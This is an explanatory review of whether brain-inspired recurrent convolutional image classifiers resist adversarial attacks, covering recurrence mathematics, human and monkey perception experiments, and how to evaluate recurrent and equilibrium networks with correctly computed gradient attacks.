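# Adversarial robustness of brain-inspired recurrent convolutional networks: which claims survive strong attacks

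## What are brain-inspired recurrent convolutional networks, and what has been claimed for them?

A brain-inspired recurrent convolutional network is an image classifier that adds some feature of the visual brain to an ordinary convolutional network, most often connections that carry activity sideways within a layer or back to an earlier one. Ordinary convolutional networks carry activity only forward, from image to label. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* reports that in the ventral stream, the chain of cortical areas with which primates recognise objects, one or several non-feedforward connections run parallel to every feedforward one. Neuroscientists build recurrent networks to model that wiring. Engineers are also interested in them because the wiring may be part of the reason people are hard to fool with the tiny image changes that defeat ordinary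 networks. The same literature covers related networks, such as those whose neurons compete, oscillate or spike, and those that first pass the image through a simulated retina or visual cortex.

### From a convolution to a recurrent layer

A convolutional layer has small grids of weights called kernels. At each position in the image, the layer multiplies the pixels under the kernel by the kernel's weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a function f, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. The kernel is the same at every position, so an edge produces the same response wherever it lies. If we leave out a constant term, the layer computes `h = f(W*x)`, where * is convolution, x is the image, W is the feedforward kernel, and h is the resulting grid of responses.

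A recurrent layer repeats this over time steps and adds its own previous responses to the sum:

`h(t+1) = f(W*x + L*h(t))`

L is the lateral kernel, which weights the last responses of a unit's neighbours. The image stays fixed, so W*x is the same at every step, and h(0) is zero. Three steps then look like this:

`h(1) = f(W*x)`

`h(2) = f(W*x + L*h(1))`

`h(3) = f(W*x + L*h(2))`

Suppose that W*x equals 1 at every position and that the weights in L add up to −0.5, so that neighbours inhibit one another. The responses over the first three steps are 1, 0.5 and 0.75, and they converge to two thirds. Each step also widens the patch of the image that can affect a unit. If W and L are both 3 by 3 kernels, the first response depends on a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, the second on 5 by 5 and the third on 7 by 7.

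Substituting each line into the next turns the loop into a stack of three layers that share their weights and all receive the image. This is called unrolling, and it works for any recurrent network that runs for a finite number of steps (van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020, *Going in circles is the way forward*). Developers train these networks by tracing the error backwards through every unrolled step, and an attacker can use the same calculation to find how each pixel affects the final answer.

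Lateral connections return a layer's output to that same layer. Feedback connections, also called top-down connections, send a later layer's output to an earlier one. For the first of two layers, adding feedback gives `h1(t+1) = f(W*x + L*h1(t) + T*h2(t))`, where T is the feedback kernel. In *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*, Spoerer, McClure and Kriegeskorte (2017) built all four combinations (neither, lateral only, feedback only, both) as small digit recognisers and ran the recurrent ones for four steps. Recurrence also adds weights, so their plain network had 9,898 parameters and the lateral one had 28,330. To test whether size alone could explain a gain, they added a feedforward control with larger kernels and 26,794 parameters. In *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy*, Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues (2020) found that recurrent networks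 also had higher ordinary, non-adversarial accuracy on natural images than feedforward networks with the same number of parameters.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model misclassifies it. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) illustrates this with a photograph of a chihuahua that a standard network confidently labels as a microwave after a change no human would notice.

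The limit is called epsilon. Under the L-infinity norm, which measures only the largest change to any single pixel value, an epsilon of 8/255 lets an attacker change a value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128. Under the L2 norm, epsilon limits the overall length of the change (the square root of the summed squares), so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after the attack. If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack at an epsilon of 8/255 makes it misclassify 600 of those 900, its robust accuracy is 30%. This figure applies only to that attack and that epsilon. The same model's robust accuracy might be 70% at 1/255, or 0% under a stronger attack at 8/255.

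Attackers differ in what they know:

- In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, meaning how much the error rises for a small change in each pixel. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), might move each pixel value by 2/255 in the harmful direction, pull any change larger than 8/255 back to the limit, and repeat this 100 times.
- In a transfer attack, the attacker makes the images on a different model and then tries them on the target. If 400 of 1,000 images made on network A also fool network B, the attack transfers 40% of the time.
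- In a query-based attack, the attacker sees only the model's answers. By submitting, say, 10,000 slightly different versions of an image, the attacker can estimate which changes do harm.

The usual defence is adversarial training. At every training step, the developer attacks the current model, for instance with ten PGD steps at 8/255, and trains it to label the altered images correctly. This takes a lot of computing power and lowers accuracy on clean images. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* reports that, as of 2024, the best adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, had needed as much computing power as a large language model and still lagged behind humans.

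### The claim and the reviews behind it

This report examines the claim that a network with a brain-like component keeps more accuracy under adversarial attack than the same network without it. A stronger version of the claim is that the component can replace adversarial training. In *Predify*, Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021) added feedback to two well-known image classifiers and reported better robustness to both natural corruptions and adversarial attacks. More recently, *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) presents a recurrent model of the retina as a competitive adversarial defence.

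Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte gave one reason to expect recurrent networks to resist attacks better. An ordinary classifier learns whatever separates the classes in its training data, including faint patterns that explain almost nothing about how the image looks, and an attacker can alter those patterns invisibly. A network that uses feedback to generate the image from its own hypothesis about what it shows has to account for the whole image. They cited two networks that use generative models in this way, but conceded that these were simple networks tested on easy problems. Their argument supports generative feedback and does not obviously extend to lateral connections, which only pass activity within a layer.

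The fullest review is *Bio-inspired Robustness* (2021), by Harshitha Machiraju, Oh-Hyeon Choung, Pascal Frossard and Michael Herzog. They compared seven studies that had little in common except that they were inspired by biology.

| Feature taken from biology | Most complex images used | What the study measured | PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven retinal sampling, several scales | ImageNet, ten classes | Robust accuracy | 5 or 20 |
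| Simulated primary visual cortex with noise | ImageNet | Robust accuracy, averaged over limits | 64 |
| Capsules (groups of neurons) with feedback | House numbers | Adversarial images that escaped detection | 200 |
| Feedback that reconstructs the input | CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy | 7 |
| Whole pathway from retina to area V4 | ImageNet | Robust accuracy | Not reported |
| Training towards the activity of mouse visual cortex | CIFAR-10 | Size of change needed to fool the model | Not compared |
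| Sleep-like replay in a spiking network | Handwritten digits | Size of change needed to fool the model | Not compared |

None of the seven adds only lateral recurrence to a convolutional network. The reviewers suggested that lateral inhibition might help because it removes redundant signals in the retina, but they reported no isolated test of it.

The reviewers concluded that adding features of human vision, feedback and noise in particular, "clearly increases the robustness" of convolutional networks. But they also wrote that the studies varied so much in metrics, parameters and datasets that it was "very hard to judge" whether any one component was useful. The second statement seems better supported. The case for feedback depends largely on two studies that the reviewers rated as extremely robust. For the capsule study, that rating is based on the share of adversarial images that a detector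 caught, not the share that were classified correctly. For the reconstruction study, the reviewers plotted results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, because it was the only dataset on which the study compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the feedback model.

The reviewers distinguished weak attacks from strong ones in their criteria, but did not discount the weakly tested studies when they drew their conclusion. They asked whether each study had used enough attack steps, citing earlier work in which going from 7 steps to 20 lowered a model's accuracy by about five percentage points. They also asked whether the experimenters had averaged gradients over many runs when a model contained noise, and whether they had compared the model with adversarial training at the same epsilon. They noticed that the experimenters who modelled the whole pathway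 had not made their adversarial images against their own model. They warned that an unrolled feedback network is so deep that its gradients may vanish or explode, which can make a standard attack fail for reasons unrelated to robustness.

A year later, much the same group ran the attacks themselves. In *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition*, Machiraju, Choung and colleagues (2022) attacked four publicly available models with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, at perturbation limits from 0.25/255 to 8/255. Robust accuracy was at least 3% lower than the original developers had reported. The models matched or beat adversarially trained versions of their baselines at the smallest limits but fell behind at 4/255 and 8/255. Their summary describes bio-inspired models as tending to be adversarially robust, but this holds only for the small limits.

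*How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) gives a less favorable assessment of models based on sleep, on feedback and on integrating information over time. It concludes that their developers either had not tested them against perturbations or had found only marginal gains over standard networks.

Whether recurrence appears to improve robustness can depend on the type of attack, even within one experiment. In *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran RAFT, a network that estimates motion between video frames, for 1, 6 or 12 recurrent steps. Accuracy under white-box PGD was similar at 1 and 6 steps and rose substantially at 12. Under transfer and query-based attacks, the extra steps made no difference. They interpreted recurrence as a possible source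 of white-box robustness, which is fair. But gradient masking would also produce a gain that appears only when the attacker relies on the model's gradients. In gradient masking, the gradients mislead the attacker although adversarial examples still exist nearby.

### Why accuracy on noisy or hidden objects is a different matter

Much of the enthusiasm for recurrence comes from experiments that did not involve adversarial attacks. In the 2017 study, Spoerer and colleagues covered digits with 50 random fragments of other digits. The plain network misread 75.6% of them, the control with larger kernels 29.6%, and the network with lateral connections 11.1%. Recurrence also helped with Gaussian noise, where the same three networks had error rates of 39.0%, 17.4% and 11.5% at the highest noise level. The researchers had expected no benefit there, because the best linear filter for a clean pattern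 remains the best after independent noise is added. *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* reviews supporting evidence that object-selective responses in the brain emerge 50 to 100 milliseconds later when something partly hides the object, which suggests extra rounds of processing.

These gains are real, but they don't establish adversarial robustness. Noise changes an image in a random direction, whereas an attacker picks the worst one, and in an image with thousands of pixel values a random direction is usually very far from the worst.

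A linear classifier shows how much more an attack can shift a score than random noise of the same size. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, every weight is either +w or −w, and the label changes once the score drops by 2,000w. Random noise that moves every value up or down by 8 levels mostly cancels out. It typically shifts the score by 8 × √3072 × w, or about 443w, so changing the label would take a shift of more than four standard deviations. An attacker who knows the sign of each weight can make every change lower the score, so moving each value by a single level lowers it by 3,072w, which is enough to change the label. For n values, the worst case exceeds the typical case by a factor of √n, which is about 55 here and nearly 390 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Deep networks are not linear, but they often behave almost linearly over very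 small changes, and an attacker can get the signs from the gradient.

Occlusion also differs from an adversarial attack. Debris changes some pixels by far more than a limit such as 8/255 would allow and leaves the others unchanged, and the experimenter scatters it without using any information about the model. A network can learn to ignore debris and still misclassify an image after a barely visible change in a particular direction.

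Garcia-Duran and colleagues tested FlyNet, a recurrent model of the fly's visual system with 45,669 neurons wired according to a map of the real connections. The model had to judge whether an approaching object would hit the observer. It kept its accuracy when they added white noise to the object's surface texture, and also under flicker, jitter and noise on the video frames. Its accuracy collapsed when they optimised the texture to cause errors.

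The two kinds of robustness can trade off. In the 2022 tests by Machiraju and colleagues, one standard network correctly classified 80% of foggy images and 43% of images with Gaussian noise. After adversarial training at 8/255, its accuracy was 57% on fog and 80% on noise. A model that resists every change within 8/255 also resists random noise within that limit, so some benefit against noise is expected. Fog changes the image by much more, so resistance to small changes doesn't guarantee resistance to fog.

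A score that pools adversarial attacks with common corruptions is hard to interpret. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) reported that their network with a simulated visual cortex beat its base networks by 18% on a benchmark that combined white-box attacks with common corruptions. The adversarial score was itself an average over several limits on perturbation size. On that average, the network trailed an adversarially trained one by about a point, but *Bio-inspired Robustness* reported the L-infinity results separately and found a gap of 25 points at 1/255.

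## Why might recurrence protect against small worst-case changes?

The biological case for recurrence depends on timing. When someone sees an image, activity first sweeps forward through the visual areas, and lateral and feedback signals take effect slightly later. If those later signals correct errors from the first sweep, people should be easier to fool when they see an image only briefly.

### Adversarial images and brief viewing

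Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether images made to fool convolutional networks also fool people who have little time to look. Nobody can compute gradients through a human brain, so they used a transfer attack. They attacked ten feedforward networks at once, because an image that fools many networks is more likely to fool a new one. They put a layer in front of each network that blurred the image towards its edges, as the retina does. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 32 of 255 levels, four times the common limit of 8.

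Thirty-eight people then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Each image stayed on the screen for 63 or 71 milliseconds, and ten high-contrast random patterns followed it. As a control, the researchers turned the adversarial change upside down before adding it to the image. The flipped change was just as strong but no longer lined up with the object, and it almost never fooled a network. Most participants did worse with the real attack than with either control:

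| Choice | Participants | Less accurate than on clean images | Less accurate than with the flipped change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

The effect was modest. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reported an effect size for what appears to be the same experiment, with the same number of participants in each group. The attack raised participants' error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped control (95% confidence interval), or about two thirds of a standard deviation. The 2018 images had fooled two networks that weren't used to make them 57% to 89% of the time.

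In another condition, neither answer was correct. For example, participants might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. They picked the targeted class more often than chance. This bias was significant when they answered quickly but not when they answered slowly, which fits the idea that later processing corrects errors. But people may also answer quickly because the attack has worked well and left them confident.

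Elsayed and colleagues took the difference between hurried and unhurried viewers as a sign that lateral and top-down connections matter for human robustness. They also suggested an alternative explanation, that unhurried people may be just as vulnerable, but to different images that attacks on feedforward networks don't find.

The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers shortened the exposure but did not manipulate recurrence itself, and a shorter exposure also gives people less information about the image. They also measured unhurried viewing less carefully, relying mainly on the observation that the altered images still look like their original class, plus an email survey in which 13 people judged an example at leisure.

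Veerabadran and colleagues later ran the cat-and-dog task without a time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with the attack and 8.9% with the control. This 4.6-point gap is within the range they had found for brief viewing, so extra time did not clearly remove the effect. They suggested that such a large change to the picture might hide useful parts of it.

The researchers then tried much smaller changes and gave people unlimited time to look. In one experiment, participants saw two versions of the same photograph, altered towards different classes, and chose which looked more like, for example, a cat. Even when no pixel value changed by more than 2 levels, their choices agreed with the attack 52% of the time, slightly but reliably above chance. A network that the researchers had not used to create the attack agreed 85.3% of the time. People therefore pick up some of the same signal but give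 it far less weight. The researchers listed recurrence as one of four differences that might explain the gap, alongside richer visual experience, the many tasks human vision serves, and explicit representation of objects and depth.

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) challenges the timing argument more directly. The researchers used adversarially trained networks to alter images, then showed them to people for 200 milliseconds. With an L2 limit of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, although later correction should have had more chance to work at 800. Changes of the same size made using a standard network had almost no effect. This supports the second explanation, because how robust people seem depends heavily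 on which network the attacker uses.

Two details weaken that challenge. No masking pattern followed the images, so the brain could keep processing them after they disappeared, even in the shortest condition. The changes were also large. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an L2 length of 30 means a typical change of about 20 levels per value. With an L2 limit above 20, an attacker can fool people by pasting another object into the picture, and their new answer is then arguably correct.

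### What lateral connections do to a small change

The experiments on people don't establish whether recurrence helps or how it could. A short calculation shows when lateral connections help.

Suppose that a recurrent layer has run until its responses stop changing. If we write the convolutions as matrix products, its steady state satisfies:

`h = f(Wx + Lh)`

An attacker now adds a small change d to the image, and the responses shift by some amount e. For a small enough change, f just multiplies its input by its slope at that point. We can collect the slopes in a diagonal matrix D. If f turns negative numbers into zero, the slope is 1 for every active unit and 0 for every silent one. The shift then has to satisfy:

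`e = D(Wd + Le)`

Moving the terms with e to one side gives:

`e = (I - DL)^(-1) D W d`

`I` is the identity matrix. Without lateral connections, the result would be `D W d`, so the connections contribute the factor `(I - DL)^(-1)` when the same units are active. This factor equals the sum `I + DL + (DL)^2 + ...`, as long as the sum converges. Each successive term represents one more pass through the lateral connections. A network that runs for only a few steps includes only the first few terms.

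If a single active unit excites itself with a weight of 0.5, this eventually doubles the effect of a change in its input. When an attacker raises the input by 1, the total increase in the unit's response is 1 at the first step, then 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 at the following steps, and it tends to 2. With a weight of −0.5, the unit inhibits itself and the increase tends to 0.67, as in the earlier example of neighbours that inhibit one another, so a third of the effect is removed.

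Inhibition also shrinks the unit's useful signal by a third, and a later layer can restore both the signal and the perturbation's effect by multiplying everything by 1.5. Reducing the responses uniformly therefore gives no protection.

With two units, the lateral connections can shrink some input changes and amplify others. Suppose both units are active and each inhibits the other with a weight of 0.5. If the attacker raises both inputs by 0.1, each unit also receives more inhibition, so each response rises by only 0.067. If the attacker raises the first input by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1, the first unit inhibits the second more and receives less inhibition in return, so the responses change by +0.2 and −0.2. The same connections therefore multiply a shared change by 0.67 and opposite changes by 2. If both require equally large changes to the image, the attacker will choose the opposite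 changes.

Whether this makes the classifier easier to fool depends on how it uses the two units. Suppose it chooses class A when the first response is larger and class B when the second is, and an image of class A gives the units inputs of 1.0 and 0.6. Without lateral connections, the responses are also 1.0 and 0.6, a lead of 0.4. With mutual inhibition, they settle at 0.93 and 0.13, a lead of 0.8, so the network looks more certain. But if the attacker lowers the first input by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.2, both inputs become 0.8 and the responses tie with or without inhibition. The smallest successful attack is the same size in both cases because inhibition doubles the effect of the attack as well as the lead.

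The result changes if the attack and the class signal lie in different directions. If the lead comes from the difference between the units, but the attacker can affect the decision only through a shared change, inhibition doubles the lead and cuts the attack's effect by a third, so the attacker needs a change three times as large as it would without inhibition. If the roles are reversed, a change one third as large is enough.

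Lateral connections therefore help only if they damp the directions an attacker can use more than the directions that separate the classes. Neither inhibition alone nor ordinary training guarantees this. Training only on clean images does little to make a network damp directions in which those images hardly vary.

The formula holds only while the same units stay active. Inhibition can also silence weak units, as it does in sparse coding. A silent unit has a slope of zero, so very small changes don't affect it. A larger change, still within 8/255, may switch the unit back on. This is one reason PGD recomputes the gradient at every step.

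### A cortical model that filters by state

One recent model suggests that realistic lateral connections favour meaningful changes. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *State-dependent filtering as a mechanism toward visual robustness*, studied a simplified model of the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process images. Each neuron prefers edges of one orientation, and the neurons form a ring in order of preferred orientation. Excitatory and inhibitory neurons connect most strongly to neurons with similar preferences. The researchers defined robustness as selective filtering, meaning that the circuit should respond to changes in shape, orientation or contrast and suppress changes without visual meaning.

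Their analysis uses the same kind of formula, with separate terms for the excitatory and inhibitory neurons. When every neuron is active, the connections simply multiply each wave-like pattern around the ring by a fixed amount:

`gain = 1 / (1 - a + b)`

Here a is the strength of recurrent excitation for that pattern and b is the strength of the inhibitory loop, in which excitatory neurons drive inhibitory neurons that suppress them. With a at 0.5 and b at 0, the gain is 2. Raising b to 1 lowers the gain to 0.67. For patterns that alternate rapidly from one preferred orientation to the next, both a and b approach zero, so the gain is close to 1 and these patterns pass almost unchanged.

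The broad patterns correspond to visual changes. All neurons respond more strongly together when contrast rises, a pattern with one cycle around the ring corresponds to a small rotation, and one with two cycles corresponds to a stretched shape. Silent neurons drop out of the calculation, so the filtering depends on which neurons are active, and the same change can affect different images differently. When the researchers made fewer neurons active, the filtering still favored particular patterns, but less strongly.

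Yan and colleagues simulated the ring with continuous firing rates and with spiking neurons, and found similar preferences in both. They also fed it images of a small striped patch through a bank of orientation filters and searched for the image change of fixed size that most altered the excitatory responses. This was a change in contrast without lateral connections, a rotation with one set of lateral weights, and a stretch with another. Random noise altered the responses much less than these structured changes did.

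They concluded that lateral connections make a system resilient to disturbances, "including adversarial inputs, even in the absence of adversarial training". The simulations don't support a claim this strong, because the researchers ran no adversarial attack on the model, which has no classifier and therefore no labels for an attacker to change. They did test random noise, but that is no substitute for an attack. Noise also had the least effect even without the lateral connections, which suggests that the orientation filters were already blocking much of it.

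The model does show that lateral weights can change which direction is most sensitive. The researchers acknowledged that finding this direction is mathematically like finding an adversarial change. Whether the connections make attacks harder depends on how a later stage turns the responses into a label. For example, connections that amplify a small rotation don't help a classifier that should ignore it, even though the rotation may be meaningful to a person.

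### How robust are the brain's own neurons?

The argument so far depends on the assumption that the primate visual system resists worst-case changes and that engineers might copy whatever makes it do so. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested that assumption with adversarial attacks on neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the ventral stream.

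The researchers could not compute the gradients of real neurons, so they built a model of them. To an adversarially trained classifier, they added a layer fitted to predict the activity at 21 recording sites, each of which may pick up several neurons. On each of six days, they used 100-step PGD on the model to find image changes that should raise or lower a site's activity as much as possible. They showed the clean and altered images to the monkey for 100 milliseconds each and counted spikes from 70 to 170 milliseconds after an image appeared. They refitted the model to the new recordings before the next day's attack. When the image changes were held to the smallest limit, an L2 norm of 1, their effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days.

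To compare neurons with artificial units, the researchers divided the change an attack caused by the normal variation of that neuron or unit across clean images. The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in a standard ResNet-50, a widely used feedforward classifier, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The comparison favoured the monkey, because the attackers had the exact weights of the artificial networks and kept the best of 100 attempts, but had only an approximate model of the neurons. The sensitivities measured in the monkey are therefore lower bounds.

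The changes that affected the neurons were tiny. A change with an L2 length of 1 is smaller than turning a single pixel from black to white. People asked whether an image with a change of that size was identical to the original were right 51% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Changes with an average length of 4 could make a site respond to an image from its least preferred category as strongly as it normally did to one from its favourite. At 10, such images drove the sites to an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for images from their favourite categories. A length of 10 is slightly less than that of a change that moves every pixel value by 8/255.

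These results weaken the case for recurrence in particular, because they show that units can be this stable without it. Cortex has many lateral and feedback connections and the adversarially trained networks had none, yet the networks' units were at least as stable as cortical neurons.

IT was still far more stable than the standard network, even though nobody had trained the monkey on adversarial images, so biology may provide some protection that ordinary training doesn't. The measurements don't identify the source of that protection, which could be recurrence, noise, visual experience or something else. Attacks designed with a better model of the neurons might also be stronger and shrink the tenfold gap.

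Guo and colleagues offered two explanations for why people seem so hard to fool. First, people's behaviour may be less robust than commonly assumed. The later experiment with adversarially trained networks suggests this is true for larger changes. Second, the brain may correct the errors when it combines signals from many IT neurons or passes them to later areas. The recordings can't rule this out, and because they stopped after 170 milliseconds, they also wouldn't show a later correction.

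Simple averaging over neurons is unlikely to be enough, because an attacker can push many neurons in a coordinated way. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to groups of about ten sites in three monkeys. The researchers chose a pattern of activity in advance and altered images to produce it. On average, the groups' activity moved 2.7 standard deviations in the chosen direction and much less in other directions. The method worked about as well when the monkeys saw rapid sequences of crops that imitated natural eye movements.

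The altered images still looked almost unchanged, and the researchers suggested that many different states of IT may produce nearly the same perception. If so, later areas would filter out much of the attack's effect while preserving the image's category, which would be a useful kind of robustness. But the researchers did not measure what the monkeys perceived, and ten sites are a tiny sample of the roughly 10 million neurons in IT.

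Inferring the brain's sensitivity from a model that predicts its activity is also risky. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, fitted 14 standard pretrained networks and several adversarially trained ones to brain scans of four people who had looked at 1,000 images. All the models predicted activity in areas that respond to faces, bodies and places about equally well, but image changes with an L2 norm of 5 disrupted the standard models' predictions. A change that disrupted one standard model had little effect on the others.

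The adversarially trained models needed larger changes to shift their predictions by the same amount. Those changes transferred better to other models and made visual sense. For example, changes that targeted the face area made images look more or less face-like. This helps explain why attacks that start from adversarially trained networks work much better on monkeys and people.

McNeal and Ratan Murty concluded that adversarially trained models represent the brain better, reasoning that a change people can't see shouldn't alter a brain model's predictions. But in the monkey recordings, changes that people couldn't detect did alter neurons' activity, so a model that is sensitive to such changes isn't necessarily wrong. McNeal and Ratan Murty collected no new brain recordings and made no claim about how biological robustness arises.

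Even if networks and people are similarly sensitive to small changes, they may draw different boundaries between categories. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of adversarially trained classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time, but the average had to be 50% because exactly one classifier in each pair could agree with the person. A more informative test used 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Engineers may therefore still be able to learn from the brain where category boundaries should lie, even if its individual neurons are no more stable than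 artificial units.

Copying the brain's wiring in detail doesn't guarantee robustness. Garcia-Duran and colleagues found that recurrent networks without their fly model's detailed biological wiring were more robust than the fly model to almost every disturbance they tested. The adversarial textures that fooled the fly model also reversed the same motion signal as reverse-phi, an illusion in which flickering contrast makes real flies, monkeys and people see movement in the wrong direction.

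## What does a proper attack on a recurrent network involve?

Reported robust accuracy is an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy. When an attack fails on an image, either no adversarial example exists within the perturbation limit or the attack missed it, and the image counts as robustly classified either way. The size of any overestimate depends on the attack.

Many published defences have later been broken. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. By 2020, nearly all developers were trying adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke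 all 13 defences they examined.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, studied nine defences that run an iterative computation on each image before classifying it, much as a recurrent network does. All nine were less robust than their developers had reported, and four lost more than half of their reported robust accuracy. Another four were slightly less robust than the same network without the defence. None of these collections is a random sample, so we can't use the counts to estimate how likely a particular recurrent network is to fail. But they do show that surviving the developer's own adaptive attack is weak evidence that a defence is robust.

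### PGD, step by step

PGD searches for a change that raises the model's loss, a number that grows as the model's confidence in the correct label falls. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. Under an L-infinity limit, the attack runs as follows:

1. Add a random change within epsilon to the image.
2. Run the model on the changed image and compute the loss.
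3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
4. Move every pixel value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss: `x' = x' + step * sign(gradient)`.
5. Pull any value that is more than epsilon from the original back to the limit, and any impossible value back into the range from 0 to 255.
6. Repeat from step 2, and keep any misclassified image found on the way.

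The sign function discards the gradient's size, so a gradient of 0.001 moves the pixel as far as a gradient of 1,000. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a simpler attack that takes a single step of size epsilon.

### Following the computation through every time step

A recurrent network computes its responses as `h(t) = F(h(t-1), x)` and gives its answer after T steps. The attacker should run the network for the same number of steps as it runs at test time, and trace the gradient back through all of them. If J(t) describes how the responses at step t depend on the previous responses, and B(t) how they depend directly on the image, the chain rule gives:

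`dh(T)/dx = B(T) + J(T)B(T-1) + J(T)J(T-1)B(T-2) + ... + J(T)...J(2)B(1)`

For the lateral layer in the previous section, J is `DL` and B is `DW`, so this is the same sum cut off after T terms. A first-pass attack uses only B(1), the image's effect on the first response.

Leaving out the other terms can reverse the direction of the attack. Suppose a linear unit inhibits itself with a weight of −1.5. Its first response is x, and its second is x − 1.5x, or −0.5x. Raising x therefore lowers the second response, with a slope of −0.5. If the network uses that response, an end-to-end attack would compute the slope correctly, but a first-pass attack would compute +1 and push the pixel the wrong way.

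The attacker also has to differentiate the output that the classifier actually reads. If a network averages its class probabilities over all time steps, the loss should be the loss of that average. Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, showed how much the choice matters. They studied equilibrium networks, which apply one layer repeatedly until its responses stop changing. They adversarially trained such a network on CIFAR-10 with up to 50 iterations, then read its answer from either the final state or an early one. Robust accuracy under ten-step PGD depended on whether the attack targeted the same state:

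| State the classifier reads | Attack through the final state | Attack through an intermediate state |
|---|---|---|
| Final | 37.8% | 70.5% |
| Early | 75.3% | 12.4% |

Targeting the wrong state overstated robust accuracy by 33 points in one case and by 63 in the other.

Even when the classifier reads only the last step, losses on intermediate steps can help the attacker because their gradients pass through fewer steps. The attacker maximises a weighted sum of the losses at all steps but judges success by the final output. Croce and colleagues used a similar attack on a defence that repeatedly adjusts an image to remove adversarial changes. They averaged the gradients over the partly cleaned images and ran 1,000 attack steps, which left 3.7% robust accuracy, compared with the 51.0% the developers had reported. The developers had used a one-step attack transferred from the undefended network,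 so averaging accounts for only part of the difference. An attacker should also try the final state alone, because for one of the equilibrium networks that left 42.7% robust accuracy, while averaging over intermediate states left 51.5%.

All this takes a lot of computation. A hundred PGD steps on a network that runs for ten time steps take 1,000 passes through the recurrent layer in each direction. With five restarts and an average over 20 random runs, the total is 100,000 passes in each direction for one image. Experimenters are tempted to run fewer iterations, but a network isn't more robust just because it takes ten times as long to attack. Athalye and colleagues argued that it makes no sense to limit an attacker to fewer than several thousand iterations.

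### Networks that run to equilibrium

Tracing a gradient through hundreds of steps also takes a lot of memory, because the computer has to store the responses at every step. Implicit differentiation avoids this for networks that settle. At equilibrium, the responses satisfy `z = F(z, x)`, and the steady-state formula from the previous section takes a more general form:

`dz/dx = (I - J)^(-1) B`

In practice, a solver avoids inverting the matrix by finding the vector u that satisfies `u = J'u + g`, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to z and J' is the transpose of J. Multiplying u by the transpose of B then gives the loss gradient with respect to the image. The computation needs only the final state, however many steps led to it.

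The formula is correct only if the network has reached equilibrium, and the unit that inhibits itself with a weight of −1.5 never does. For an input of 1, its responses are 1, −0.5, 1.75 and so on, with swings that keep growing. Implicit differentiation still gives a slope of 1/(1 + 1.5), or 0.4. If the network uses the second response, the true slope is −0.5, so the attack again changes the input in the wrong direction.

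Yang and colleagues found the same problem in a trained network. They allowed the solver only eight iterations, and the mismatch between z and F(z, x) stayed above 75% of the size of F(z, x). Accuracy under ten-step PGD with the implicit gradient was 79.97%, higher than the 78.24% on clean images. When they instead unrolled a few steps from the final state, robust accuracy fell to 37.07%. Square, an attack that uses no gradients, reduced it to 5.95%. An experimenter who relies on implicit differentiation should therefore measure the mismatch, including on attacked images, because an attack can move a network to a state where the solver no longer converges.

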